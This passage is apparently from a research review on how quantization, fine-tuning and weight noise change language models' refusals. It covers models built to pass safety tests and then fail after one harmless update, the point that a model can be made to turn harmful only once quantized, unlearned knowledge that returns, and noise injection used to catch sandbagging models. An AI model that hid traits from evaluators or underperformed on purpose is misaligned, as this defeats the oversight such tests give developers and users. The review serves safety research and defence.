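Only Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start shift and Llama's free-start shift passed the main significance tests. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to the judge. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies without knowing which build wrote which, and weighted them to represent all the prompts. These human labels give a larger shift because the judge often missed replies that began with something like a refusal, started to comply and then hit the 128-token limit. The 95% interval for the human estimate runs from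 6.0 to 33.4 points, so the direction of the shift is much more certain than its size.

Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so the drop in compliance doesn't mean it is better at recognising harm. The drop almost disappeared when Kaya began Llama's replies to the same jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", so on these prompts it seems to depend on how the model opens its reply.

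Qwen3-4B shows why such effects need a second test. On an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit copy complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The study covers only three small models from two developers, mostly with greedy decoding and one short reply per prompt. Only the forced-start replies have human labels, and Kaya did all the labeling. The judge, itself a 4-bit Qwen model, matched those labels on 78% to 90% of replies. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, gave both main shifts the same direction as the judge did, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain them. The two settings also used different prompts, so it is hard to say why Qwen2.5-3B shifted in one and not the other.

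### Equal size, different directions

Any perturbation as large as 4-bit rounding might have produced these shifts, so Kaya built models whose weights differed from the original by as much as the 4-bit copy's did, but in other patterns. In the six-weight example, the mirror image W − E reverses every error, giving errors of (0, −0.001, −0.001, −0.002, 0.002, 0). A shuffled control assigns the same errors to different weights in the group, such as (0.002, 0, −0.002, 0.001, 0, 0.001). The Gaussian controls replace the errors with random noise of the same length in each row of the matrix. Kaya also scaled the real error to half and twice its size.

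| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image, −E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error, ½E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error, 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The effect of the rounding error seems to depend on its direction, not only its size. The six random controls, which matched the real error in size, changed compliance by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, and neither average differed significantly from zero. The mirror images moved compliance in the opposite direction from the real error, although neither shift was significant by itself.

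The first-order estimate explains the pattern. For a small perturbation aE,

Risk(θ + aE) − Risk(θ) ≈ a · (∇Risk · E).

The right-hand side is proportional to a. For random perturbations, ∇Risk · δ is positive about as often as negative, so its average is near zero. Across hundreds of prompts, compliance can change roughly linearly with a, even with greedy decoding. Between a = −1 and a = 2, compliance rose by about 4.6 points per unit of a in Qwen2.5-3B and fell by about 7.2 in Llama.

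Comparing E with −E also separates the part of the shift that reverses with the sign of the error from the part that stays the same. In Llama, the part that reverses is half the difference between the two results, (−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0 points, and the part that stays the same is their average, (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3 points. Up to a third of Llama's shift could therefore be a general response to weight changes of this size.

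The controls are weaker evidence that rounding errors are special. The random results for Llama have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real 4-bit result is less than two standard deviations from their average. Llama's three shuffled controls average −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. For Qwen2.5-3B, the real result is almost three standard deviations from the average. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only for the two cases that had already shown a shift. The real rounding error may not be special among possible weight changes, and these two cases may have stood out because its effect happened to be large.

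Some individual random controls changed Llama's results by 6 or 7 points. This need not contradict the flat safety basin that Peng and colleagues found, because they mapped it with plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused. Llama complied with nearly half of Kaya's jailbreak prompts, so many of its refusal margins on those prompts were probably close to zero.

Because the direction of the error matters, an attacker can also build a model that behaves well at full precision but causes harm once someone quantizes it.

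### Likelihood and quality scores

People who quantize models often check how well the copy still predicts ordinary text. Kaya measured the log-likelihood each copy assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. With half the rounding error, Llama's loss rose by only 0.005 per token, which raises perplexity by about 0.5%, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

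Each time the error doubled, from ½E to E to 2E, Llama's likelihood loss grew six to eight times larger (0.005, 0.038 and 0.224), but its behavioural shift less than doubled. One reason is that a model's average loss on text sampled from itself is lowest at its own weights. The slope there is zero, so for small perturbations the loss grows with the square of their size. Compliance with harmful requests has no such minimum, so it can change in proportion to the perturbation. A small weight change can therefore noticeably affect refusals with a negligible effect on likelihood. The likelihood loss also doesn't indicate the direction of the shift, since Llama's mirror-image build lost likelihood too but moved compliance the other way.

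Across formats and models, too, a larger drop in likelihood didn't always come with a larger change in refusals. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, reduced likelihood the most in every model, but it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start rate by only 0.7 points. Under standard 4-bit rounding, Llama had the smallest drop in likelihood of the three models but the largest free-start shift.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested the same shortcut, using reply-quality scores in place of safety tests. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models with up to about 7 billion weights. It pairs quality measures, such as similarity to a reference answer, with measures of refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. For each of the 36 pairs, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

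In nine combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while quality improved or dropped by less than 2 points. For example, refusals fell by 68 points in the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, even though its quality score rose by 8.5 points. A second judge model agreed with the main one on 89.9% of a large sample, and its judgments didn't change the classification of any of these nine combinations.

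Rounding alone may not explain the size of these drops. An 8-point gain in quality is surprising for a rounded model, and Kadadekar ran the AWQ and GPTQ copies in different software from the others. A difference in the chat template, for instance, could have affected both scores. Kaya controlled for this by sending identical tokens to two programs, whose full-precision results did not differ significantly. Kaya still found shifts that likelihood did not predict.

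### Why audits disagree

A quantization method that preserves safe replies in one model can reduce them in another. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested two models on 1,067 difficult safety questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 4-bit method called QUIK left the share of safe replies almost unchanged (93.3%, against 93.1% for the original), while AWQ lowered it to 89.5%. For Mistral-7B, AWQ gave the highest share of safe replies among the quantized versions (83.1%, against 84.8% for the original), and QUIK gave the lowest (76.4%).

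The same model can also become more or less compliant depending on the quantization method. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0% with one 4-bit method and fell to 11.0% with AWQ. These changes amount to only 13 and 11 replies out of 300. However, Kaya also found a small rise on the same set of requests with ordinary 4-bit rounding, which makes the increase in *Jagged Robustness* more credible.

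One explanation is that different methods produce errors in different directions. Kaya compared the GPTQ and MXFP4 errors with those of the simplest rounding method. For Llama, the median cosines were 0.32 for GPTQ and 0.07 for MXFP4, where 1 would mean the same direction. Whether refusals rise or fall depends on how the error lines up with the gradient of that model's refusals, so it can't be predicted just from knowing that a model was quantized to 4 bits or with AWQ.

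The distribution of margins matters too. *QuantiBias* (2026) treats rounding as a random shift in each margin, with a standard deviation σ that doubles for every bit removed. The expected rate of biased answers is then

R = ∫ ρ(m) · Φ(−m/σ) dm,

where ρ(m) describes how the margins are distributed over prompts and Φ(−m/σ) is the chance that a margin m crosses zero. As with random noise, narrow margins cross zero far more often than wide ones. This can explain why refusals of plainly harmful requests remained intact in *QuantiBias* while bias in open-ended answers got worse.

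Random crossings also raise compliance when most prompts near the boundary are on the refusing side. But they can't easily explain why Llama's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, or why reversing the error reversed the direction of the change. Those results require the error to move many prompts in the same direction.

Other research also suggests that rounding does more than add random noise. As *Sirius-Tiamat* summarises it, work by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) on 16 language models found that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly,

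m′ ≈ c · m + b, with c usually below 1,

and that this formula predicts how many decisions flip. In the small model that *Sirius-Tiamat* tested, c stayed close to 1 and b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. There, m is the margin of whichever answer the original preferred, so a falling margin predicts churn. It doesn't determine whether the flips lead to more refusals or fewer.

Incoherent replies can add to the apparent disagreement. Agnihotri and colleagues found that rounding the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits raised compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%, but also raised the share of incoherent replies from 3% to 42%. Some of the apparent compliance may therefore have been useless repetition. By contrast, a multiple-choice safety test can miss the loss of refusals altogether. Kharinaev and colleagues gave such a test to Llama-3.1-8B and to a version with its refusals removed, and both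 scored 73.9%.

Some methods also train the model to prepare it for low precision, so their effects combine rounding with fine-tuning. *Q-resafe* (2025) includes tests in which the training data contains harmful instructions and replies. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that this kind of training, called quantization-aware training, tends to weaken safety, while the evidence on rounding after training is inconclusive.

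### What predicts a change in refusals

Bit width is a useful guide at the extremes. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction, and the 8-bit copies in Kadadekar's audit changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.6 points. In Kharinaev and colleagues' study, human raters judged 13.5% of replies from one 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B unsafe, compared with 7.4% from the original, and found far more gibberish in the copy's replies.

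At 4 bits, the format matters more than the exact number of bits. Q4_K_M, a common format for running models on personal computers, did not significantly shift either of Kaya's two affected models. Another format with the same 5.0 bits per weight raised Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start compliance by 4.1 points. In Kadadekar's audit, Q4_K_M changed judged refusals by at most 2.7 points, while AWQ changed them by up to 57. The results for Q4_K_M are good but limited to small models, and Kadadekar still rejected one of six Q4_K_M copies.

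Model size may predict how badly quantization damages a model, but not whether the model will refuse more or less often. The largest losses in Kadadekar's audit came from a 1-billion-weight model, and Qwen3-1.7B broke down at 4 bits while Qwen3-4B stayed mostly coherent. But Kaya's two 3-billion-weight models shifted in opposite directions. None of these refusal audits tested a model with more than about 8 billion weights.

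Refusals are also a poor guide to other behaviour. In Qwen3-4B, 4-bit rounding raised compliance with requests to deceive from 42.7% to 53.7%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness hardly changed (51.5% to 51.9%).

Measuring a model's internals has not so far been a reliable way to tell whether quantization has changed its refusals. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies, the internal direction associated with refusal stayed almost the same, with a cosine above 0.97, even where refusals collapsed. Kaya found that rounding shifted the models' internal state the expected way along this direction, but similar shifts also occurred in copies whose behaviour didn't change.

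The wording of refusals may be more informative. In Kadadekar's audit, copies that refused less often also tended to begin their replies in more varied ways. A score based on four such features flagged all ten of the most worrying copies (the nine above and a borderline case) and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized copies. But Kadadekar designed and calibrated the score on these same copies, so it may do worse on others.

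The dependable alternative is to run each quantized copy and its original on the same prompts and measure the shift between them, with an 8-bit copy for comparison. This is practical for small models. All of Kaya's logged runs, including the controls, took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory.

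## Models that behave alike but respond differently to the next update

Two models can give identical replies to every prompt and still behave very differently after one more step of fine-tuning. Comparing a quantized copy with its original therefore shows how rounding changed the model's replies, but not how the copy will respond to the next weight change.

A harmful trait that doesn't appear in a model's replies may be absent, meaning nothing in the weights would produce it, or suppressed, meaning the weights could still produce it but something keeps it out. Standard tests also miss conditional misalignment, but the right prompt reveals it. A suppressed trait may stay hidden under every prompt until the weights change.

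If a trait appears after an update, the model may already have had it in suppressed form, or the update may have taught it. The evidence for suppression is stronger if the update contains no information about the trait, and if a comparison model that never had the trait doesn't acquire it from the same update.

### Same outputs, different gradients

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman and colleagues prove that a model's current replies alone can't show how it will behave after an update. A statically aligned model gives no forbidden replies now, but it may give one after a gradient step, in which case it isn't robustly aligned.

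The proof uses a network with two linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The output doesn't change, because

W₂A⁻¹ · AW₁x = W₂W₁x.

Rescaling does change the gradient, and an example with single-number weights shows how much. Suppose the output w₂w₁x is a refusal margin, so the model refuses when it is positive. Both weights are 1 in the original network, and rescaling changes w₁ to 20 and w₂ to 0.05. Both networks then train for one step on the same example, with x = 1 and a target of 0.9. They both output 1 before the step, so the error e is 0.1. With squared-error loss and a step size η of 0.1, each weight falls by the other weight times η·e·x, which is 0.01.

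| Network | Weights before | Margin before | Weights after | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Rescaled | 20 and 0.05 | 1 | 19.9995 and −0.15 | −3.00 |

The target for the training example was a slightly smaller margin. The original network's margin shrank a little, while the rescaled network's margin shrank so much that it stopped refusing. The rescaled network's output is about 14 times as sensitive to changes in its weights. Its gradient is therefore also about 14 times as long, so the same step size moves the weights about 14 times as far. Together, these two effects make the change in the margin about 200 times as large.

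With single numbers, the output can only move towards the training target and past it. Matrices allow much finer control. Bakman and colleagues show that varying one number inside A moves the updated output for a chosen prompt continuously towards plus or minus infinity, whichever they pick, so it must pass through the forbidden value. The result needs only mild conditions, such as the network not already fitting the training examples perfectly. A second theorem extends this to many prompts at once, and the number of forbidden replies that one step can produce grows with the number of hidden neurons.

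No input–output test can distinguish the original network from the rescaled one, because both produce exactly the same logits for every prompt. To find the difference, a tester has to inspect the weights or change them.

This is compatible with continuity, which guarantees a safe radius around each set of weights separately. The two networks lie at different points in weight space, (1, 1) and (20, 0.05), and their slopes differ. With a step a thousand times smaller, even the rescaled network's margin falls only to 0.996. The theorem shows that a tester cannot learn the slope from the outputs.

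For any update data and step size, some network passes every test and then fails after the update. That doesn't mean a single network fails after every update, because A depends on the data and the step size. The proof also assumes that only two linear layers at the end of a simple network are trained. Low-rank adapters have the same freedom, since multiplying A by an invertible matrix and B by its inverse leaves BA unchanged. But a real transformer has many other layers, so the theorem shows that this failure can happen without showing how often it does.

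### Language models built to fail

Bakman and colleagues tested whether language models can behave this way by training some to pass safety tests and then fail them after one harmless update. They did the same for honesty, measured by accuracy on trivia questions, and for privacy, measured by whether the model revealed facts about fictional authors that it was supposed to withhold. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

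| Data for the single update | Ordinary model, AdvBench safety | Constructed model, AdvBench safety | Constructed model, trivia accuracy | Constructed model, private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.549 | 0 |
| Alpaca instructions used in construction | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 1.00 |
| Other Alpaca instructions | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 1.00 |
| Dolly, another instruction set | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.526 | 1.00 |
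| School maths problems | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.549 | 0 |

Before the update, the constructed model looked about as safe as the ordinary one. One training step on 32 everyday instructions then cut its safety score from 0.954 to 0.085. The score fell less on two other lists of harmful requests, to 0.54 and 0.43. Results were similar for Mistral-7B, whose AdvBench score fell from 0.948 to 0.044.

Whether the model failed depended on the update. At this step size, 0.0001, updating the constructed Llama on maths problems barely affected it, and updating it on Dolly left its trivia accuracy almost intact. However, a version built for a step ten times larger also failed after a maths update. The construction didn't work for a step ten times smaller. The resulting model already failed the test before the update, scoring only 0.54, and barely changed after it, scoring 0.53.

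Once the failure was triggered, 200 steps of training on other Alpaca instructions restored the safety score only to 0.317. The model built for a step size of 0.0001 also failed at every step size tested between that and 0.001, so its builder would not need to know exactly how somebody else would train it.

In a separate experiment, the researchers had Llama conceal random strings of text that would appear only after an update. Larger adapters could hide more strings, with the number growing roughly in proportion to the adapter's rank as it rose from 2 to 16, as expected from the second theorem.

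All the failures in these experiments occurred in models that the researchers had built to fail. They don't claim that ordinary training produces such models, and the ordinary Llama in the table stayed near 0.97 after every update. Unlike the networks in the proof, the constructed models also differ slightly from the ordinary ones before the update, so a sufficiently thorough test might expose them. Bakman and colleagues reply that a builder could train the model to pass any known test by adding that test to the training data. That is a serious concern for someone who downloads a model from an untrusted source, but it has little bearing on a developer's own model.

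### Unlearned facts that return

Most evidence of suppressed traits in models not designed to fail comes from unlearning. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular content, such as copyrighted text, private details or knowledge useful for making weapons. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen that content.

Rounding a model's weights can undo training meant to remove specific knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to remove knowledge of news articles or the Harry Potter novels while preserving the model's general ability. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding.

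One model's score for reproducing passages from the novels was 13.0 at full precision and 12.4 at 8 bits, but 75.6 at 4 bits. A comparison model trained without the novels scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits. Rounding the weights can't have taught the first model the text, so they must still have contained most of it at full precision.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. In the six-weight example from the previous section, the rounding step was 0.005 and a weight of 0.013 became 0.015. If unlearning had moved that weight to 0.0135, rounding would still have produced 0.015 and erased the change. A shift of 0.0005 is a tenth of a 4-bit step, so a randomly placed weight has about a 10% chance of rounding to a different level. At 8 bits the steps are about 17 times smaller, so the same shift always changes the level.

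*QUAIL* (2026) gives a formal version of this explanation, in which rounding cancels unlearning if most weights move by less than half a step. That threshold is too high, since a weight that moves by almost half a step changes level nearly half the time. The explanation also seems incomplete. The few weights that do change level move by a whole step, which on average makes up for the weights that don't change. Post-training also moves the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by only about 0.0003 each, yet 4-bit chat models still behave like chat models. Unlearning must therefore be more fragile than ordinary post-training for some further reason.

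This kind of recovery doesn't always happen. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for reproducing news text only from 1.1 to 5.8, and there was no recovery on the novels. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, although its 4-bit models lost some general ability.

Fine-tuning on other material can bring facts back too. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a Llama-2 chat model forget the names of invented authors. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same authors or on questions about the names of different authors. The questions about different authors restored more of the names, although they didn't mention the forgotten authors. In one case, a few training steps on these questions brought names back, while many steps on the other facts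 restored none. Nobody could guess these names from the training questions, so the model must have retained them.

An earlier benchmark, *BLUR* (2025), concluded that recovery is stronger when the new text overlaps more with the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues point out that its datasets differed in size, so some models trained for more steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, the advantage of related text mostly disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text restored answers about as well as related text. However, Yoon and colleagues reported each model's best score at any step, which makes recovery look stronger than it would be after a typical run.

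*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that training on new text can make a model more likely to give replies containing forgotten facts, even if the text doesn't contain those facts. This can happen when the text's gradients overlap more with the gradients of those replies than with those of replies that omit the facts. But some recovery may be unrelated to suppression. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) found that in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, even a model retrained without the facts could recover them after an update. Researchers therefore need to give the retrained model the same update before they attribute the recovery to unlearning.

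### A test for information that remains

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give absence an exact definition. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether an organisation was founded in 1948 or 1949. If U(θ) are the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

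where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the final weights would be no different, apart from chance, if the true answer had been the other one.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so they approximate it with a retraining test. After unlearning a set of independent facts, they retrain the model on four fifths of them and ask about the rest. The retraining can teach the model to stop withholding answers, but it can't teach it the remaining facts. They compare the resulting accuracy with that of the original model after the same retraining:

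recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model.

For facts that Llama 3 had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that preserved general ability. But for random birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, two of the three methods had a recovery rate below 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A control model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining.

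A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the information is gone. If each fact were hidden in a separate part of a model's weights, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by making a model hide some birthdays but keep similar ones. Retraining still raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, though they are unsure whether the result would hold in more natural cases.

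These experiments concern facts, and a tendency to deceive may be stored differently. Still, the contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning is worrying because the harmful personas that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o seem to come from pretraining. If personas behave like facts in this respect, later training may suppress them more often than it removes them.

### Adding noise to find what a model hides

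Since tests of replies can miss suppressed traits, some researchers test the model's neighbours instead. In the scalar example, adding noise of equal size to every weight can reveal the difference, because it would shift the rescaled network's margin about 14 times as much as the original's. But noise in proportion to each layer's weights, as in the safety-basin experiments, would affect both networks equally, because changing either weight by 10% changes the margin by 10% in both.

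Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used noise to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Noise should make an honest model worse, but it may disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before it damages its abilities. The researchers increased the noise from 0 to 0.01 per weight, repeated this with five random draws, and calculated

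φ = best score with noise / score without noise.

φ was between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models. A simple classifier based on φ was 96% accurate on held-out models.

Most of these models underperformed because their prompt told them to, so noise may have just made them worse at following instructions. The largest ratios are also partly an artefact of multiple-choice tests. A model with a φ of 10.3 must have started below 10%, and random answers alone would have raised its score to about 25%. This doesn't apply to the maths problems, which had no answer options, or to models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, but noise raised scores in those cases too.

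In the most realistic case, Mistral Large was told to do its best, but its prompt also included a note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. It solved 66.6% of 30 maths problems without noise, while two noisy copies solved all of them. Even here, the motive to underperform came from the prompt. The method also finds only hidden ability, which a tester can recognise by a rising score. A model with hidden hostile aims would not necessarily score any better under noise.

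In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, in which one team built models to mislead another. The second team classified at most two of the five models correctly. The researchers tried adding noise only after they knew which models were sandbagging. They thought the method showed promise but found no strong evidence that it would have let the second team win.

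### Measuring the size of the neighbourhood

Another approach measures how much of the surrounding weight space behaves like the model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call this its local volume. They pick a random direction u and find the distance r(u) at which the average KL divergence from the original reaches a small limit, usually 0.01. For a model with n weights,

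volume ∝ average of r(u)ⁿ over random directions u.

One study compared two image classifiers, one of which was trained to fail on a separate set of pictures. This "poisoned" classifier had the smaller volume, even when the researchers measured it without those pictures. They hoped the method might eventually detect hidden behaviour such as scheming.

Measuring the neighbourhood's volume is a poor way to detect a single direction in which a small weight change sharply alters behaviour. For the small language model Pythia-31M, the estimated chance of hitting the neighbourhood at random is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. If the neighbourhood were an ellipsoid and one of its axes became a thousand times shorter, that exponent would grow by only 3, which is too little to distinguish from error in the estimate.

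EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, later tried it on language models that other researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The group expected weight noise to change these models more than aligned ones. On average it changed them slightly less, and the measurement separated the two kinds poorly. Large random changes to the models' internal activity did separate them, as earlier work had found. The two methods still gave different results when the group added weight noise only to the layer whose activity it had disturbed.

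The method also failed to pick out unusual inputs. Treating inputs with a small local volume as suspicious scored 0.38, where 0.5 is chance, and a second version scored 0.57. The best method based on internal activity scored 0.76. EleutherAI has since stopped this line of work. One set of deliberately misaligned models isn't enough to settle whether weight noise could ever detect misalignment, but the result removes much of the reason to expect that it could.

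None of these detectors was tested on models like those that Bakman and colleagues built. The most direct way to test such a model is to update it. In the sandbagging study by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in every model that was hiding its ability, although it also improved some honest ones. A developer could likewise fine-tune a model briefly on harmless data that users are likely to choose, then repeat the safety tests. This check would have exposed the constructed Llama if the developer had used Alpaca or Dolly data, but with maths problems at the same step size, the model would have passed with 92% safe replies.

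## What makes value-relevant behaviour stable or fragile

A developer who fine-tunes a model once and retests it learns how the model responds to that update, but users will make many others. It would be more useful to have a model whose behaviour survives most small changes. The first-order estimate shows what a developer can try to control. A refusal with margin m survives a weight change δ for roughly as long as

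‖∇m‖ · ‖δ‖ · |cos φ| < m,

where φ is the angle between δ and the margin's gradient. The developer can widen the margin m, flatten the slope ‖∇m‖, or limit the length and direction of later changes.

### Wide margins

Wide margins seem to explain why models keep refusing plainly harmful requests under noise and rounding, while their replies to jailbreaks and ambiguous questions flip. But this evidence compares different prompts on the same model, so it doesn't show that a model with wider margins would be more stable, because its slopes might also be steeper.

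Suppose a developer doubles every entry of the last matrix, which turns the network's internal activity into logits. Every margin doubles, so at a sampling temperature of 1, a request with a margin of 2 now gets a refusal 98.2% of the time instead of 88.1%. Halving the temperature would have the same effect on the refusal rate. But a change to any earlier layer now also shifts the logits twice as far, so it takes exactly the same change as before to flip the greedy reply.

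The more useful quantity is m/‖∇m‖, roughly the length of the shortest weight change that flips the reply. A direct test would be to train two models to refuse equally often but with different ratios, then give both the same update. The test would also have to measure over-refusal, since training that strengthens refusals of harmful requests may also strengthen refusals of similar harmless ones.

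### Training under noise

One way to flatten the slope is to train a model to work well even when its weights are noisy. Chen and colleagues replace the usual loss L with its average over random perturbations,

L_noise(θ) = E[ L(θ + ε) ],

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on every weight. At each step, their program adds fresh noise, calculates the gradient at the noisy weights and applies it to the clean ones. Because curvature raises the average loss under noise, this training favours flat regions.

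They pretrained the 127-million-weight GPT-2 model this way, with s = 0.01. Its loss on the kind of text it was pretrained on was 2.97, slightly worse than an ordinary copy's 2.94. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised this loss to 3.37 in the noise-trained model and 3.49 in the ordinary one, so noise training prevented about a quarter of the forgetting.

Chen and colleagues found a larger benefit in a shorter pretraining run, when they compared models that had moved the same distance. Fine-tuning on other web text over a distance of 1.1 raised the noise-trained model's loss from 3.11 to 3.37 and the ordinary model's to 4.90. At this distance, an older method called sharpness-aware minimization, which trains against an approximate worst-case perturbation, did slightly better (3.26), although Chen and colleagues present their own method as the best of those they tried. Sharpness-aware minimization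 did worse only at distances above about 2.3, but it needs twice the computation per step.

GPT-2 has no safety training to lose, so these results concern text prediction. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, applied a similar idea to refusals, using zeroth-order optimization. This method estimates a gradient from the loss at two perturbed points:

g = [ L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv) ] / (2β) · v,

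where v is a random direction and β sets the size of the perturbation. Averaged over many directions, g is the gradient of the noise-averaged loss, so both methods have the same target. A single estimate is very unreliable, however. Liu and colleagues therefore started with 100 steps of ordinary safety training and used zeroth-order steps only to finish, on the layers where noise and rounding did the most damage.

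The table shows how often Llama-3-8B complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| Perturbation | Original model | After safety training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise | 20.3% | 15.3% | 13.7% |

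Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement. If the test used 300 prompts, as the rates suggest, the drop from 14.7% to 12.3% is only seven replies. However, the extra steps added only 13% to the training time and left average accuracy on ability tests almost unchanged. They also did better on average than the same number of additional ordinary steps.

It is less clear whether flatness caused the gain. When Liu and colleagues applied zeroth-order steps to all layers, compliance under weight noise didn't change, although this is the perturbation closest to the one used in training. With 4-bit weights, compliance fell to 6.7%, lower than when they applied the steps only to the selected layers.

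A model can also be flat on average and still be steep in a harmful direction. Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B along the gradients of the secure and insecure code datasets from the emergent misalignment experiment. Refusals broke down much sooner along the insecure direction, while general knowledge held up equally well along both. Random noise almost never points in such a direction, so noise training should help more against rounding than against harmful fine-tuning. Neither group tested its method against harmful fine-tuning.

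### What averaging over noise guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove a sharper form of the slope limit given earlier, which covers every direction, including harmful ones. Imagine a cloud of noisy copies around a model, and let p be their average score on a safety test, between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning moves the centre of the cloud. If this move is short compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the two averages come from nearly the same set of models and can't differ much. In symbols,

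p_after ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_before) − ‖δ‖/s ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. For Qwen2.5-7B, with noise level s = 0.003 and an average score of 0.9, a weight change of length 0.001 leaves a guaranteed score of 0.83, and one of length 0.01 leaves only 0.02. To guarantee a score of 0.8 after the harmful fine-tuning run of length 0.071, s would have to be 0.16, eight times the size of a typical weight. The noisy copies would still have to score 0.9 on average at that noise level, but real models break down at far lower levels.

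The bound also applies to the average score across the cloud rather than to the model at its centre. A small weight change can sharply reduce a single model's safety even though the average changes gradually. To benefit from the guarantee, an operator would have to deploy noisy copies. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing just one, and give a further bound on how far its score is likely to fall below the average. But that bound depends on the Lipschitz constant of the unaveraged score, which is unknown. With greedy decoding and pass/fail labels, the score jumps as the weights change, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

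### Penalties for moving away

Instead of changing the original model, a developer can restrict later fine-tuning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Such a company wants to prevent broad misalignment without stopping the model from learning the customer's task. One of the defences penalises changes in the model's output probabilities:

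L = L_task + λ · KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ₀),

where θ₀ is the original model and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of harmful legal, medical or security advice. The penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions by an average of 92%. With medical advice, the rate fell from 19.8% to 1.6%. A different penalty, on changes in the model's internal activity, had almost no effect, leaving the rate at 20.2%.

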